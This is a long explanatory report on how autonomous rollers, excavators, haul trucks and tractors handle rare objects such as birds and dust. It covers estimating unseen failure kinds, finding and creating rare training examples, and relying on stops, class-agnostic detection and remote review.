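The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. "Bird" could be one kind, or "gull on bare soil in low sun" could be. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect with data from motion sensors worn by two people. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt gave 44 kinds, and dividing them further by intensity gave 78. Each division increased the share of the data in kinds with too few examples. With even finer divisions, about 95% of the data fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. They found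 the same share in records of 275 hospital admissions, but that was almost inevitable with so few admissions split by detailed diagnosis. A machine supplier could make its estimate look better by merging kinds.

Checking the estimate repeatedly is also risky, because a developer who checks every week and releases the software as soon as the estimate looks low enough may have had a lucky week. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. In a test on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with 538 categories of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Showing that it was below 1% would take many more.

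A log of stops also leaves out everything the machine failed to detect. A low Good–Turing estimate could therefore mean that a roller has met nearly every kind of obstacle, or that it fails to detect the unfamiliar ones. Even a record of all errors can mislead if it doesn't separate false positives from missed detections. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such records can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

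### Why each further fix removes less risk

Suppose 10,000 kinds of odd event can stop a machine. The most common happens once every 100 hours, the next once every 200, the tenth once every 1,000, and so on. Together they stop the machine about once every 10 hours. The table shows what happens if developers fix them one by one, starting with the most common, and every fix works.

| Kinds fixed | Share of stops removed | Average hours between remaining stops |
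|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 10% | 11 |
| 10 | 30% | 15 |
| 100 | 53% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 43 |

The first fix removes 10% of the stops, and the thousandth removes only 0.01%. Finding out what to fix also takes a long time, because the thousandth kind of stop happens once every 100,000 operating hours, or about twice a year in a fleet of 100 machines.

This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare kinds together make up a large share of all events. If the most common kind instead occurred once every 20 hours, and each kind after it half as often as the one before, the machine would still stop about once every 10 hours at first, but fixing the ten most common kinds would remove 99.9% of the stops.

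In Koopman's more extreme example, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each appears about ten times, and the developers may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the developers see only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. In his summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that repeatedly testing a vehicle and fixing its failures may never make it safe enough, so the vehicle must also be able to detect that it has met something new.

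The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has shown that work sites have such a distribution. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide. Rare events don't always cause errors, either. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case can be easy even if developers never saw it. A fire engine visiting a building site is probably one such case.

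But the table optimistically assumes that every fix works. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the main problem is that most data contain very little information about dangerous events, because these events are rare and happen in very complex surroundings. They call this the curse of rarity, and argue that it isn't essential whether the distribution has a long tail.

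Liu and Feng's mathematical argument is about training. At each step, the training program calculates how each example in a batch would change the network, and applies the average. If only a small share ρ of the examples relates to dangerous events, the others add random variation to the average but no useful information. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the variance of the average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the program could ignore the ordinary examples. If one example in a million matters, the program needs at least a million times as many examples to be equally precise. The problem gets worse as a vehicle gets safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to train on.

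The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average. This is more plausible for a planner learning to avoid crashes than for an object detector, which learns what soil and trucks look like from ordinary images. So the factor of a million is probably too high for perception, although the general point still applies.

Koopman's argument requires many kinds of surprise, while Liu and Feng's works with only one. If tumbleweeds are the only thing that confuses a haul truck, and it meets one every 10,000 hours, one successful fix would solve the problem, so there is no heavy tail. But if the tumbleweed is in view for ten seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, it appears in only 100 of the 360 million images taken in that time. Developers could deal with this by finding or creating more pictures of tumbleweeds, but that approach would hardly help against 100,000 different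 surprises. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that near misses are informative too, so developers don't have to wait for crashes.

### Clusters, new sites and software updates

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that events are independent. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considers this assumption reasonable when the situations the software must respond to are rare, and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. A nesting bird stays where it is, so the surroundings don't reset between stops. The roller that stops 120 times a shift beside a lapwing's nest would add 2,400 stops to the log in 20 working days, nearly a quarter of the 10,000 in the Good–Turing example.

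Suppose those 10,000 stops came from only 800 separate episodes. Besides the 120 kinds that caused a single stop, another 40, including the lapwing, caused many stops but in only one episode each. Counted by episode, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of meeting a new kind is (120 + 40)/800, or 20%, instead of 1.2%. The 1.2% may be about right for the next stop, which is quite likely to be caused by the same bird, but the 20% is a better guide to the next episode, after the bird has gone.

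Pananjady and colleagues show that the error can be even larger. In their example, each event tends to repeat the one before, and the Good–Turing estimate averages 25% or less although the true chance of a new kind is at least 75%. To correct this, they compare each event only with events far enough away in time to be nearly independent of it. If the influence of one stop lasts for about 100 stops, a log of 10,000 stops carries about as much information as 100 independent ones.

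Clustering also makes a record with no misses weaker evidence of safety. Suppose ten machines run for a total of 5,000 hours on one site over three months without missing a person, but the danger arises only in very dusty months, when a miss is certain. The record then amounts to three independent trials, one for each month. If a share p of all months is that dusty, the chance of three months without a miss is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches 63%. So more than half of all months could still be dangerous. If one machine had instead worked for a month on each of 30 independent sites, the total hours would be about the same, but the upper limit on p would fall to about 10%.

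Operating hours from one place are weaker evidence of safety in another. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much a self-driving car's winter record supports a claim about summer driving in the same city. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. This assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A company that moves its excavators from a dry site to a muddy one can't be that confident that the new site is no more dangerous, so its earlier hours would probably count for even less.

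Software updates can restart the count of operating hours. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that every update potentially invalidates earlier experience. If 100 machines work 40 hours a week and get new software every week, each version runs for only 4,000 hours. Even with no recorded misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would stay at 0.00075 per hour, or 150 a year for the fleet, however many years it operated.

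Discarding all earlier hours is probably too strict, because many updates change little, and developers can run old recordings through the new perception software to compare its detections. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the sensible middle position that each version needs some road testing, because reliability doesn't always improve from one to the next. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted by Chambers, agrees that the assumption of no change is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because it gives the best case, and a company whose claim fails even in the best case has claimed too much.

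### Whether a small site has a shorter tail

Most of these arguments come from research on road vehicles, but a closed site may have far fewer kinds of surprise because its manager controls who comes in. Koopman similarly writes that robotaxis still need remote assistants except within tightly constrained operating limits.

But a fence doesn't keep out birds, dust or frost, and the driverless trucks at Jimblebar, a mine closed to the public, braked for tumbleweeds. Koopman also points out that an edge case can be a new combination of ordinary things. Twenty kinds of object, 10 positions, 5 kinds of light and 5 kinds of ground make 5,000 combinations. A detector will handle most of them correctly, but nobody can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong.

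There is also little time to learn the conditions on a building site. Five machines on a six-month job run for a total of about 5,000 hours, then move to a site with different soil, wildlife and trades. Mining trucks, by contrast, can drive around the same pit for years. A mine therefore probably has a shorter tail of rare conditions than a public road, at least for people and vehicles, but a construction fleet that changes sites twice a year could still face a long one. No published data seem to settle this.

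Contractors could test whether each site has only a few kinds of rare conditions by recording the cause, site, date, machine and software version for every stop. They would need to fix the list of causes in advance and count repeated stops in the same episode as one. If a site has few kinds, the number of different causes recorded should level off after a few thousand hours. If it levels off on every site but jumps each time the machines move to a new one, the fleet meets many kinds of rare conditions even though each site has few. For a fair comparison, a road fleet would have to use an equally detailed list of causes.

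Bluelight's 60,000 safety stops would probably be enough for a first attempt if the company published their causes. Missed detections would take more work because people would have to look for them in the recordings. If a miss happens once every 1,000 hours, they would need to watch about 3,000 hours of video to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

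## Finding, creating and learning from rare examples

To improve how its perception software handles a rare condition, a team needs examples of that condition, which it can record on site, find in old recordings or create artificially. All of these methods help, but most measured gains are only a few points of average precision, and nearly all come from road data. The methods help least with objects that a machine missed without anyone noticing, because nobody knows to look for them.

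### Choosing what to record

A machine with 16 cameras, each taking ten images a second, produces about 4.6 million images in an eight-hour shift, far too many to label. Software on the machine therefore has to select what to keep. It can use triggers, which are rules that save the data from a few seconds before and after some event.

Besides saving data at every stop, Deere can run a background program that looks for "new and interesting images", according to Miller. The company doesn't explain how the program picks them. The table compares a stop with three other possible triggers for saving data.

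| Trigger | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The machine stops | False positives, such as birds and dust | Obstacles the machine fails to detect |
| A person intervenes | Errors that someone sees in time | Errors when nobody is watching |
| The sensors disagree | Dust that only the lidar reports, or a worker whom only the camera detects | Objects that every sensor misses |
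| A detection has a low score | Objects close to the threshold | Confident mistakes |

A library built only from events where the machine stopped would contain thousands of birds and dust clouds but hardly any people the machine had failed to detect. Training on it would mostly make the machine stop less often.

Stops triggered by Deere's anomaly detector add some variety to the library, because they can bring in unexpected objects before anyone has thought of a name for them. The Next Web (2022) gives the example of a billboard that has fallen into a field.

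None of these triggers reliably catches a confident mistake. A trigger for sudden jolts might have saved recordings of the rock that five driverless trucks drove over in British Columbia. Software could also flag late detections, such as a person first reported at 5 metres who had been in plain view from 20 metres, but this works only if the machine eventually detects the person.

Random recording has no such bias, but it is slow. Suppose 100 machines each work 40 hours a week and miss a person once every 1,000 hours, which makes four misses a week in total. If the machines save a random 1% of their data, they will record one of these misses about every 25 weeks, and someone still has to notice it in the recording.

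Some recordings are of little use for training the detector. Joe Liefer of Deere told Mobility Engineering Technology that the tractor would detect when dust had blacked out its view and stop. The camera images from such a stop don't show what was behind the dust, so nobody can label it unless another sensor detected it.

Low confidence can also help decide which saved recordings people should label first, an approach called active learning. Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp (2025), in *HeAL3D*, estimated a lidar detector's uncertainty partly from each object's distance and number of points. When trained on samples chosen this way, the detector matched its full-dataset score with only 24% of the KITTI road data. This greatly reduces labelling, but it is weak evidence about rare objects, and active learning still passes over anything the detector gets confidently wrong.

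### Searching recordings for similar scenes

After the first bird stop, a team will want to know whether its old recordings contain more birds. If nobody labelled birds at the time, it can search with embeddings. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar lists. The software compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

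similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers and the bird picture's were (3, 4), an old image with the embedding (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and one with (4, −3) would score 0. The software ranks all the old images by this score, and people look through the highest-ranked ones.

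In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) tested how well search finds rare examples, using 423,798 road images. To establish the right answers, they had people check every image for 90 rare classes, including dogs, wheelbarrows and excavators. This took more than a minute per image, or over 7,000 hours across eight months. For each class, they averaged the embeddings of five example images and ranked the test images by similarity to that average. They also tried searching with written descriptions.

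The best method had a mean average precision of only 8.3% with example images and 14.3% with text. Searching is still much better than browsing at random. With text, if a class appeared in K images, the first K results included about 18% of them on average. Suppose ten of the roughly 79,000 test images show a donkey. Someone browsing would find about one per 7,900 images, but if the average held for donkeys, the first ten search results would include about two.

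Small objects are especially hard to find because an embedding of a whole image mostly reflects the background. The best text method divides each image into 4,096 patches and uses the one that matches best, but it still scored only 14.6% for animals. A distant bird 10 pixels across would probably be even harder to find. Embacher and colleagues also found that searches for fog returned images taken through dirty windscreens. A construction team searching for fog could easily collect images taken through muddy lenses instead.

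A bird that keeps coming back is easier to describe by its motion than by its appearance. *RefAV* (2025) provides 10,000 written queries for finding events in driving logs, and uses a language model to turn a query into a short program that searches the recorded tracks of objects. A team could ask for anything that came within 10 metres, left and returned three times in a minute. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.2% balanced accuracy at picking the right moments, where guessing would give 50%, and a score of 36.4 out of 100 for also following the right objects. A search based on tracks can't find an object that the software never detected, because that object has no track.

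People who search recordings for rare scenes usually check only the results the search returns. For the nuPlan driving dataset (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024), reviewers looked at 100 results for each type of scene, then refined or dropped searches that returned too many wrong ones. The developers cared less about scenes the searches missed. That is reasonable for collecting training examples, but a team can't use such a search to show that its recordings contain no overlooked people.

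Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, tested whether searching for rare objects to train on improves a detector. Software cropped objects out of more than 40,000 road images, used embeddings to pick out about 10,000 unusual ones, and had a vision-language model describe them. Tsujimoto then trained the CenterPoint detector on a random tenth of the data plus another tenth chosen for its bicycles and motorcycles. It scored 34.6 on motorcycles and 11.2 on bicycles, compared with 31.1 and 7.5 when trained on a random fifth.

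Labelling the full dataset would have helped far more, giving scores of 55.3 for motorcycles and 37.4 for bicycles. Tsujimoto points out that the selected fifth reached about 80% of the full dataset's overall score, but the random fifth reached 77%. The search also began with an ordinary object detector that cropped the images, so it could not find anything the detector missed.

### Training on a few examples

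The simplest way to give rare examples more weight is class-balanced resampling, which uses images containing rare classes more often during training. Peri explains that this distorts training. If strollers are far more common in training than on the road, the detector reports too many of them.

Some developers therefore switch resampling off towards the end of training. Peri tried this for the last 5 of 20 passes through the data. CenterPoint's score for rare classes rose from 4.3 to 7.4, but its score for common classes fell from 77.1 to 73.8. PointPillars, another lidar detector, got worse on common, medium and rare classes.

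Adding broader labels during training raised CenterPoint's rare-class score from 3.5 to 4.3 without lowering its common-class score, which also rose slightly. Peri gave each object three labels, for example "child", "pedestrian" and "object", so that the network could apply what it learned from common classes to rare ones. Peri ignored the broader labels after training, but a work machine could keep them, so that its detector would still report an object when it couldn't distinguish a gull from a helmet.

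Few-shot adaptation takes a detector already trained on a very large collection of images and adjusts it with a handful of new examples. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) tested this on road images with 18 classes. With five examples per class, a detector first trained on a limited collection scored 2.0. Training it first on a larger collection and using a text-based classifier raised the score to 15.1.

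For the rare classes, however, the improved detector scored only 4.3 with five examples and 4.8 with thirty. Every class had the same number of examples in this test, so a shortage of examples at this stage can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that classes such as debris have no typical appearance, so five pictures of rubbish would do little to help a detector recognise other rubbish, whereas five pictures of lapwings might be enough to adapt it to lapwings.

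The choice of examples matters too. Peri reports that five randomly chosen examples of strollers, often small, blurred or partly hidden, gave a score of 13.1 for that class. Five large, clear examples gave 18.5, although Peri had picked them because they worked well on other test images. The largest gain came from a 2024 public competition, whose winners scored 45.4 over all classes, about twice the score of the researchers' best method.

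Giving a model a few examples may help less when the images come from unusual sensors. Most methods did poorly on the image collections in *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) even with examples, and those collections include thermal images and X-rays. A method that works for a team's ordinary cameras may not work for its thermal camera.

### How a new class can make an old one worse

Birds and dust are hard negatives, meaning harmless things that a detector mistakes for obstacles. A team can label them as background, which trains the detector not to report them, or give them their own class, as Deere does with "floaters". A separate class is safer because the detection still reaches the planner, which can use the object's position and movement to choose a response.

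Adding the class can still make the detector worse at detecting people. Suppose a team adds 500 pictures of birds and labels only the birds. If 200 of the pictures also show workers, standard training treats those unlabelled workers as background. Madan and colleagues identify this as a general flaw in how developers adapt detectors to new classes.

The safest remedy is to label every person, vehicle and animal in the new pictures. If that is too much work, the training program can skip the penalty for classes that nobody checked for in a given picture. Madan and colleagues also used a model's own predictions to fill in missing labels. This takes little work, but the model will probably fail to label the same half-hidden workers that are difficult for the detector.

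Complete labels don't remove the risk entirely, because all classes share most of the network. When Tsujimoto selected data for bicycles and motorcycles, the score for buses fell from 59.7 to 58.1. The score for pedestrians also fell, from 73.2 to 72.9, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

An overall score can hide such losses. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, Mostipak, who works for the data software company Voxel51, compares two detectors on a set of everyday photographs. The one with the higher overall score, 0.396 against 0.381, does worse on many rare classes. A team should therefore run the old and new detectors on the same recordings, at the thresholds the machine will use, and list every person the old one found and the new one missed. It should also count how often the new detector labels a person as a bird, because the machine may then keep driving.

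### Simulated, pasted and generated examples

If a team can't find enough real examples, it can create some. A simulator renders whole scenes from 3D models and produces exact labels for them. A simpler method is to paste a cut-out object into a real picture. Generative models can draw a new object into a picture, replace the background or produce the entire image.

*SynthDrive* (2025) reports some of the clearest gains for rare classes. Adding 20% more training data, all of it synthetic, to real road images raised the score for motorcycles by 4.0 points and the overall score by 2.1. Creating about 40,000 synthetic A-frame signs and 20,000 warning tripods raised average precision on these rare categories by 3.5 points. Similar objects often stand around roadworks, so this result should carry over to building sites better than most results would.

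Variety seems to matter more than realism in synthetic images. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which varying the light, textures, backgrounds and poses helped more than making the images look real. A team with a small budget should probably make many crude images of birds in different positions before it makes a smaller number of realistic ones.

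A pasted bird may also have unnaturally sharp edges, and the network may learn to recognise those edges instead of the bird. Shoeb and colleagues warned of a similar problem with pasted obstacles. On a machine with stereo cameras or lidar, the team also has to create matching distance data, or the bird will appear in the image but not in the point cloud.

None of these methods can create an object that nobody has thought of. Random shapes, like the lumps that Neural Distribution Prior generates on the road, partly avoid this limitation.

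### Whether the gains hold on real images

Detectors trained only on synthetic images usually do worse on real ones. Hofmeijer and colleagues call this the synthetic-to-real gap and think it may never close completely, because some real variation can't be predicted. They also report that adding even a few real images often helps a lot, though nobody is sure why. The real images may stop the detector from relying on artefacts found only in synthetic ones.

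*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) describes the same pattern for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images. Detectors trained only on simulated data did poorly on real recordings and improved markedly as the researchers added real data to the training set.

The gap also differs greatly between classes. *RealDriveSim* (2025) trained a detector on its synthetic images and tested it on real street images from the Cityscapes dataset. The detector scored 67.6 for cars and 56.4 for people but only 17.7 for trucks. A construction company that used the same data would get its weakest results on trucks, which are among the most common vehicles on its sites.

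*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tests a more promising approach, in which researchers reconstruct a real area in 3D and generate new images of it. The table shows the average precision of one camera detector, DETR3D, on real images from that area.

| Training data | Overall | Within 15 m | 30–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images of the area | 48.8 | 86.9 | 29.9 |
| Real images from elsewhere | 40.0 | 84.3 | 23.6 |
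| Synthetic images only | 45.5 | 81.7 | 27.5 |
| Synthetic images and real images from elsewhere | 51.0 | 84.7 | 33.6 |

The combination in the last row did better overall than real images of the area. But nearly all of its advantage over real images from elsewhere came at longer distances. Within 15 metres, where a roller or excavator most needs to detect people, the synthetic images added only 0.4 points.

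The result also depended on reconstructing the test area. When the synthetic images didn't include that area, the score was 29.4. On a building site, a team would have to redo the reconstruction often. The researchers also made a first attempt at creating a rare event by editing a car so that it overtook and stopped, but they used only ordinary cars, and the main scores don't measure performance on rare objects.

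Synthetic images can also serve as test data. An engineer can vary the fog in a scene, keep everything else the same and see when the detector fails, which is impossible outdoors. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that simulated tests have reproduced many trends from real ones. The results depend on how accurate the simulation is, so a team should use simulated tests to find weaknesses and real recordings to show that it has fixed them.

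### Searching for failures with generated scenes

A team can use software to find difficult scenes instead of guessing which ones they will be. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) present one such method, called AUTHENTICATION, in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*. It starts with a real picture of a white car, a lorry or a drone. One model separates the object from its background, and a generative model then creates a new background from a description of conditions such as fog, glare or a dust storm.

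The generative model starts from random noise and refines it in steps. At each step, the software calculates which small change to the image would increase the object detector's error, then makes that change. The object stays the same, so any failure must come from the new surroundings.

Zarei and colleagues report that 6.58% of the generated images made the detector fail by missing the object, mislabeling it or reporting something that wasn't there. That percentage equals 5 out of 76, and 76 is the number of generated car images they measured for similarity to the original. If it comes from those images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. They don't give a failure rate for images made without the guidance, so it isn't clear how much the guidance helped.

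Missed cars tended to be in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain, and the network had focused on the road in about two-thirds of these misses. In the examples shown, the failures persisted when Zarei and colleagues changed the car's colour or set the scene in winter. They also had GPT-4o explain each image, but it reported far too many failures. Only about 17% of its judgements were right on car images that the detector had handled correctly.

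The study doesn't test whether training on these images improves a detector. The method leaves the object unchanged, so a car in a generated dust storm has no dust in front of it. For dusty sites, this means the method can show that a dusty background confuses a detector, but not how much the dust would hide a worker. The method also needs a picture of the object, so it can't be used to discover unfamiliar ones.

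*Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes a larger system. One part, Meteor, looks for failures in millions of hours of driving data and proposes a cause, such as the software underrating small, low obstacles that blend into the road. It then searches for similar scenes to test the idea and, if they confirm it, selects training examples. The other part, Genario, generates variations of the failure with different objects, light and weather.

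These are company claims, and Mobileye gives no figures on how many failures the system has found or fixed. It says Meteor doesn't target "black swan" events, combinations so rare that they practically never recur. Meteor would target Deere's birds because they kept causing the same failure, but it might not target a billboard in a field.

Mobileye also receives data from more than 8 million vehicles every day. A company with a few dozen excavators will see most odd events only once, so it would have much more trouble telling a recurring weakness from a one-off failure.

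### What Bedrock says about real and simulated data

Among the builders of driverless excavators in these sources, only Bedrock Robotics has discussed its training data in any detail, and it has released no measurements. In LeadDev's *Hard-won lessons on building and scaling ML models* (2025), technology chief Kevin Peterson said the company retrained an open-source model on its own recordings. It had to build many of the datasets it needed because they did not exist, and it ran many simulations before putting machines to work. The summary of Stack Overflow's podcast with Peterson, *Building brains for bulldozers*, describes real data as still relevant and simulation as essential for scale.

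Peterson also recalled that at Waymo, a model designed for cars worked well on trucks after training on about 10% more data, all of it from trucks. This is encouraging for a company that wants to move from excavators to dozers, but it is a recollection without published results. Ten percent of a robotaxi company's data could be more than a construction company has in total. Cars and trucks also share the same roads, signs and traffic, while an excavator's camera points down at a trench past a moving arm. The recollection doesn't cover rare objects, which a model could still miss even if it worked well on trucks overall.

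Peterson recommends tools that automatically group similar failures, so that engineers don't have to read every log. These tools would suit bird stops well, because 120 stops beside one nest would form a single group, but they can't group failures that nobody recorded.

### From the first bird stop to a tested fix

Suppose a roller stops for a lapwing, and the team wants to prevent such stops without making the roller worse at detecting people. The numbers in this example are invented. The team could proceed as follows:

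1. **Save the raw data.** The roller keeps 20 seconds from every sensor, from before any filtering, along with the software version and all detection scores.
2. **Find the step that caused the stop.** Engineers replay the recording. If the detector labelled the lapwing a person, new training may help. If an unnamed cluster of lidar points stopped the roller, the detector also has to recognise the bird, and the software has to match that detection to the cluster.
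3. **Search for birds, and for people who could pass for birds.** One search looks for lapwings, gulls and crows. Another looks for helmets above trench edges, crouching workers and people half hidden by soil.
4. **Label everything.** Reviewers mark every person and vehicle in the selected images as well as the birds.
5. **Fill the gaps.** The team pastes birds into some training images and stages difficult poses with real people in front of a parked roller. Deere did something similar when it hired actors of different shapes, sizes and races to pose in fields, in shadow and bright sun, according to Fierce Electronics' *John Deere posed actors in fields to train AI for self-driving tractors*.
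6. **Set test data aside by site.** All recordings of one nest go either into training or into the test. Otherwise the detector could pass by recognising the same bird on the same patch of ground.
7. **Train on old and new data together.** Birds get their own class and their own score, so that a high score for "bird" doesn't automatically lower the score for "person".

The team then compares the two versions on real recordings. The old one stops for 90 of 100 passing birds, and the new one stops for 8. In 2,000 encounters with people, the old one misses 4 and the new one misses 12. Misses have tripled, though the drop in detection from 99.8% to 99.4% might look small enough to accept in exchange for 82 fewer stops.

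The problem is in the 200 encounters where the person was partly hidden. The old version missed 2 of those people (1%), and the new one missed 10 (5%). The team should reject this version, add more partly hidden people to the training data and test the retrained version on new recordings, because the team has already seen the results on the old ones.

Suppose the next version stops for 15 of 100 birds but still detects everyone the old version detected. It is the better version, even though it is worse at ignoring birds. To show that it mislabels fewer than one person in 1,000 as a bird, the team would need about 3,000 independent encounters with people without such an error. Three thousand images of the same four workers would not be enough, because they are not independent.

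Finally, the team runs the new version in the background on working rollers while the old one stays in control. The software saves every case in which the old version stopped and the new one would have kept driving, and people check whether the object was a bird. This could expose errors that didn't appear in tests on recordings. It won't expose cases in which both versions miss a worker, because the software saves only cases in which the old version stopped.

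## Stopping, human review and site rules when an object is not recognised

A machine that can't identify an object can still stop for it, and several builders of autonomous rollers and tractors rely on this. This works well for slow machines, as long as their sensors detect the object. But frequent stops reduce how much work gets done, and a person or system must decide when the machine can move again. Companies therefore add remote reviewers and closed zones, which can also fail. Standards and European law require protection against missed detections only in general terms, and the acceptance tests from Britain, Japan and France include no animals.

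### The case for stopping

Crewline, a four-person startup, converts ordinary rollers into autonomous ones. Its roller moves at about 3 miles per hour inside a geofence, a digital boundary that a foreman draws on a tablet. Fast Company explains that the roller can brake when its software cannot interpret its surroundings, because nothing is likely to hit it from behind. A car that did the same on a motorway would cause crashes, so its software has to recognise far more.

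With Autoware's default response time and braking, a roller at 3 mph (about 5 km/h) stops in 1.6 metres, while a haul truck at 40 km/h needs about 32 metres. The roller's software only has to determine whether the next few metres are clear, without identifying what is in the way, and short distances are the easiest to measure. A stereo camera with a depth error of 4 metres at 50 metres has an error of only 4 centimetres at 5 metres.

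Crewline also runs an object detector on the roller, using stereo cameras at the front and rear. Larger vision-language models in the cloud support the detector. A separate safety controller defaults to a safe mode, and people can trigger an emergency stop on the machine or remotely.

Dynamic Site Solutions, the contractor in Crewline's 30-day trial in Austin, reports that daily downtime fell from six hours to less than one. If the remaining downtime includes nuisance stops, and each took three minutes to clear, the roller made fewer than 20 nuisance stops a day. The trial's lack of accidents is weaker evidence because, by the rule of three, 30 days without an accident are compatible with a true rate as high as one every ten days.

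Euro.cz's *Česká stavební firma Stavosil testuje jako jedna z prvních plně autonomní válec* describes a similar roller on a Czech road project that stops for any person or object on its planned path. *Obstacle detection and safeguarding for a high-speed autonomous hydraulic excavator* (Leger, Rowe and colleagues, 1998) describes a much earlier system, which combined obstacle detection with a motion detector that halted the excavator when an unexpected person or vehicle approached. Such a detector might well halt an excavator for a gull too.

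### Harmful stops and missing stops

Crewline's argument depends on low speed, and not every construction machine moves slowly. An excavator may stay in one place, but if it turns at 10 revolutions a minute with its bucket 8 metres from the centre, the bucket moves at about 30 km/h. For haul trucks, hard braking can itself cause an accident, partly because haul roads have traffic behind them. At Jimblebar, trucks slid out of their lanes when they braked hard after sudden detections.

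Some tasks are unsafe to interrupt. An excavator lowering a pipe into a trench could stop with the pipe hanging over workers, and a truck could stop just past the crest of a ramp, where the next driver can't see it. Developers have to define a safe way to stop for each task, such as moving the pipe clear of the trench first. This takes longer than stopping immediately, so the machine has to detect the obstacle earlier.

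Frequent stops can also make a machine hardly worth using. In *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (Kramer, 2026), Tyler Zima, a product manager at the equipment dealer RDO, says that in 2024 Deere's autonomous tractors stopped for many things that staff thought they shouldn't, and that uptime was very low. AGDAILY reports that Carbon Robotics, which sells a competing system, also names frequent stoppages as a barrier to adoption. Zima's account is more convincing because a dealer has little reason to exaggerate the faults of a product it sells.

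When a machine stops too often, people who need to finish a job may loosen its settings. Suppose birds keep stopping a Crewline-type roller, and a foreman shrinks its stopping zone from 5 metres to 2. The roller takes 1.4 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 2.1 metres in that time. The 5-metre zone would leave more than a metre between them once the roller stops, but with the 2-metre zone the person would reach the roller while it is still moving.

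None of these safeguards works if the sensors miss the object, because then nothing triggers a stop. Crewline's argument covers a detector that is unsure, but a detector can also classify a crouching worker as ground with high confidence. Low speed still helps, since most people can step away from a machine moving at walking pace. But a worker in a trench, or one facing the other way beside a noisy compressor, may not notice the machine in time. A machine that relies on stops therefore still has to detect objects just as reliably, even though identifying them matters less.

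### How Aurora and Sabanto treat unnamed objects

Class-agnostic detection suits this approach. Aurora's software must account for every sensor measurement, so it treats anything that is not a known object or part of the fixed surroundings as a generic object. It tracks generic objects that move and predicts their paths, so the planner can slow or stop the vehicle.

Aurora doesn't discuss birds, but its rule would treat a gull that matched no known class as a generic moving object. The truck would slow down or stop if the gull's predicted path crossed its own, and could continue once the gull left. A gull that kept returning would slow the truck down each time.

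The rule can't help when there is no measurement to explain, such as when dust blocks every laser pulse before it reaches a worker. The software could also wrongly attribute a worker's few lidar points to the dust. Even the static surroundings change on a building site, so the software would have to work out whether a new mound is an obstacle or part of the ground.

The tractor company Sabanto uses a simpler method. Two 3D infrared sensors on the front of the tractor cover three zones. An object in the farthest zone triggers only a warning. If it enters either of the nearer zones, the tractor stops and pauses its mission, according to Sabanto's help page *Error*.

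A crow in a nearer zone would stop the tractor just as a child would. This is a strength, because the tractor can't ignore a child it has mistaken for a crow. However, someone then has to step in before the tractor can continue. Sabanto advises customers to prevent further stops by planning a new route with a hole around the object. That would work for a fallen tree or a lapwing's nest, but not for a crow that has flown away. The sensors also face forwards, so a roller with the same design would have no protection when reversing, which is about half of its work.

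Eurovia, a road surfacing company, uses detection zones around BOMAG rollers that still have an operator aboard. Highways Magazine reports that movement within 5 metres triggers alarms, with a critical zone at 2 metres, and that a separate system brakes for pedestrians and obstacles in the roller's path. If a pigeon triggers either system, the operator can see that at once, but a driverless roller needs another way to identify the cause.

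### Remote review at Deere

Deere addressed this by sending images to remote reviewers. In March 2023 it bought SparkAI, a startup whose service it already used. The Robot Report explains that a robot sent images to the service when its software had low confidence, and several trained specialists and a decision program then resolved the case within seconds. According to Miller, the tractor could restart after a false positive without anyone notifying the farmer, who got a report at the end of the job. The farmer had to decide what to do only when the obstacle was real.

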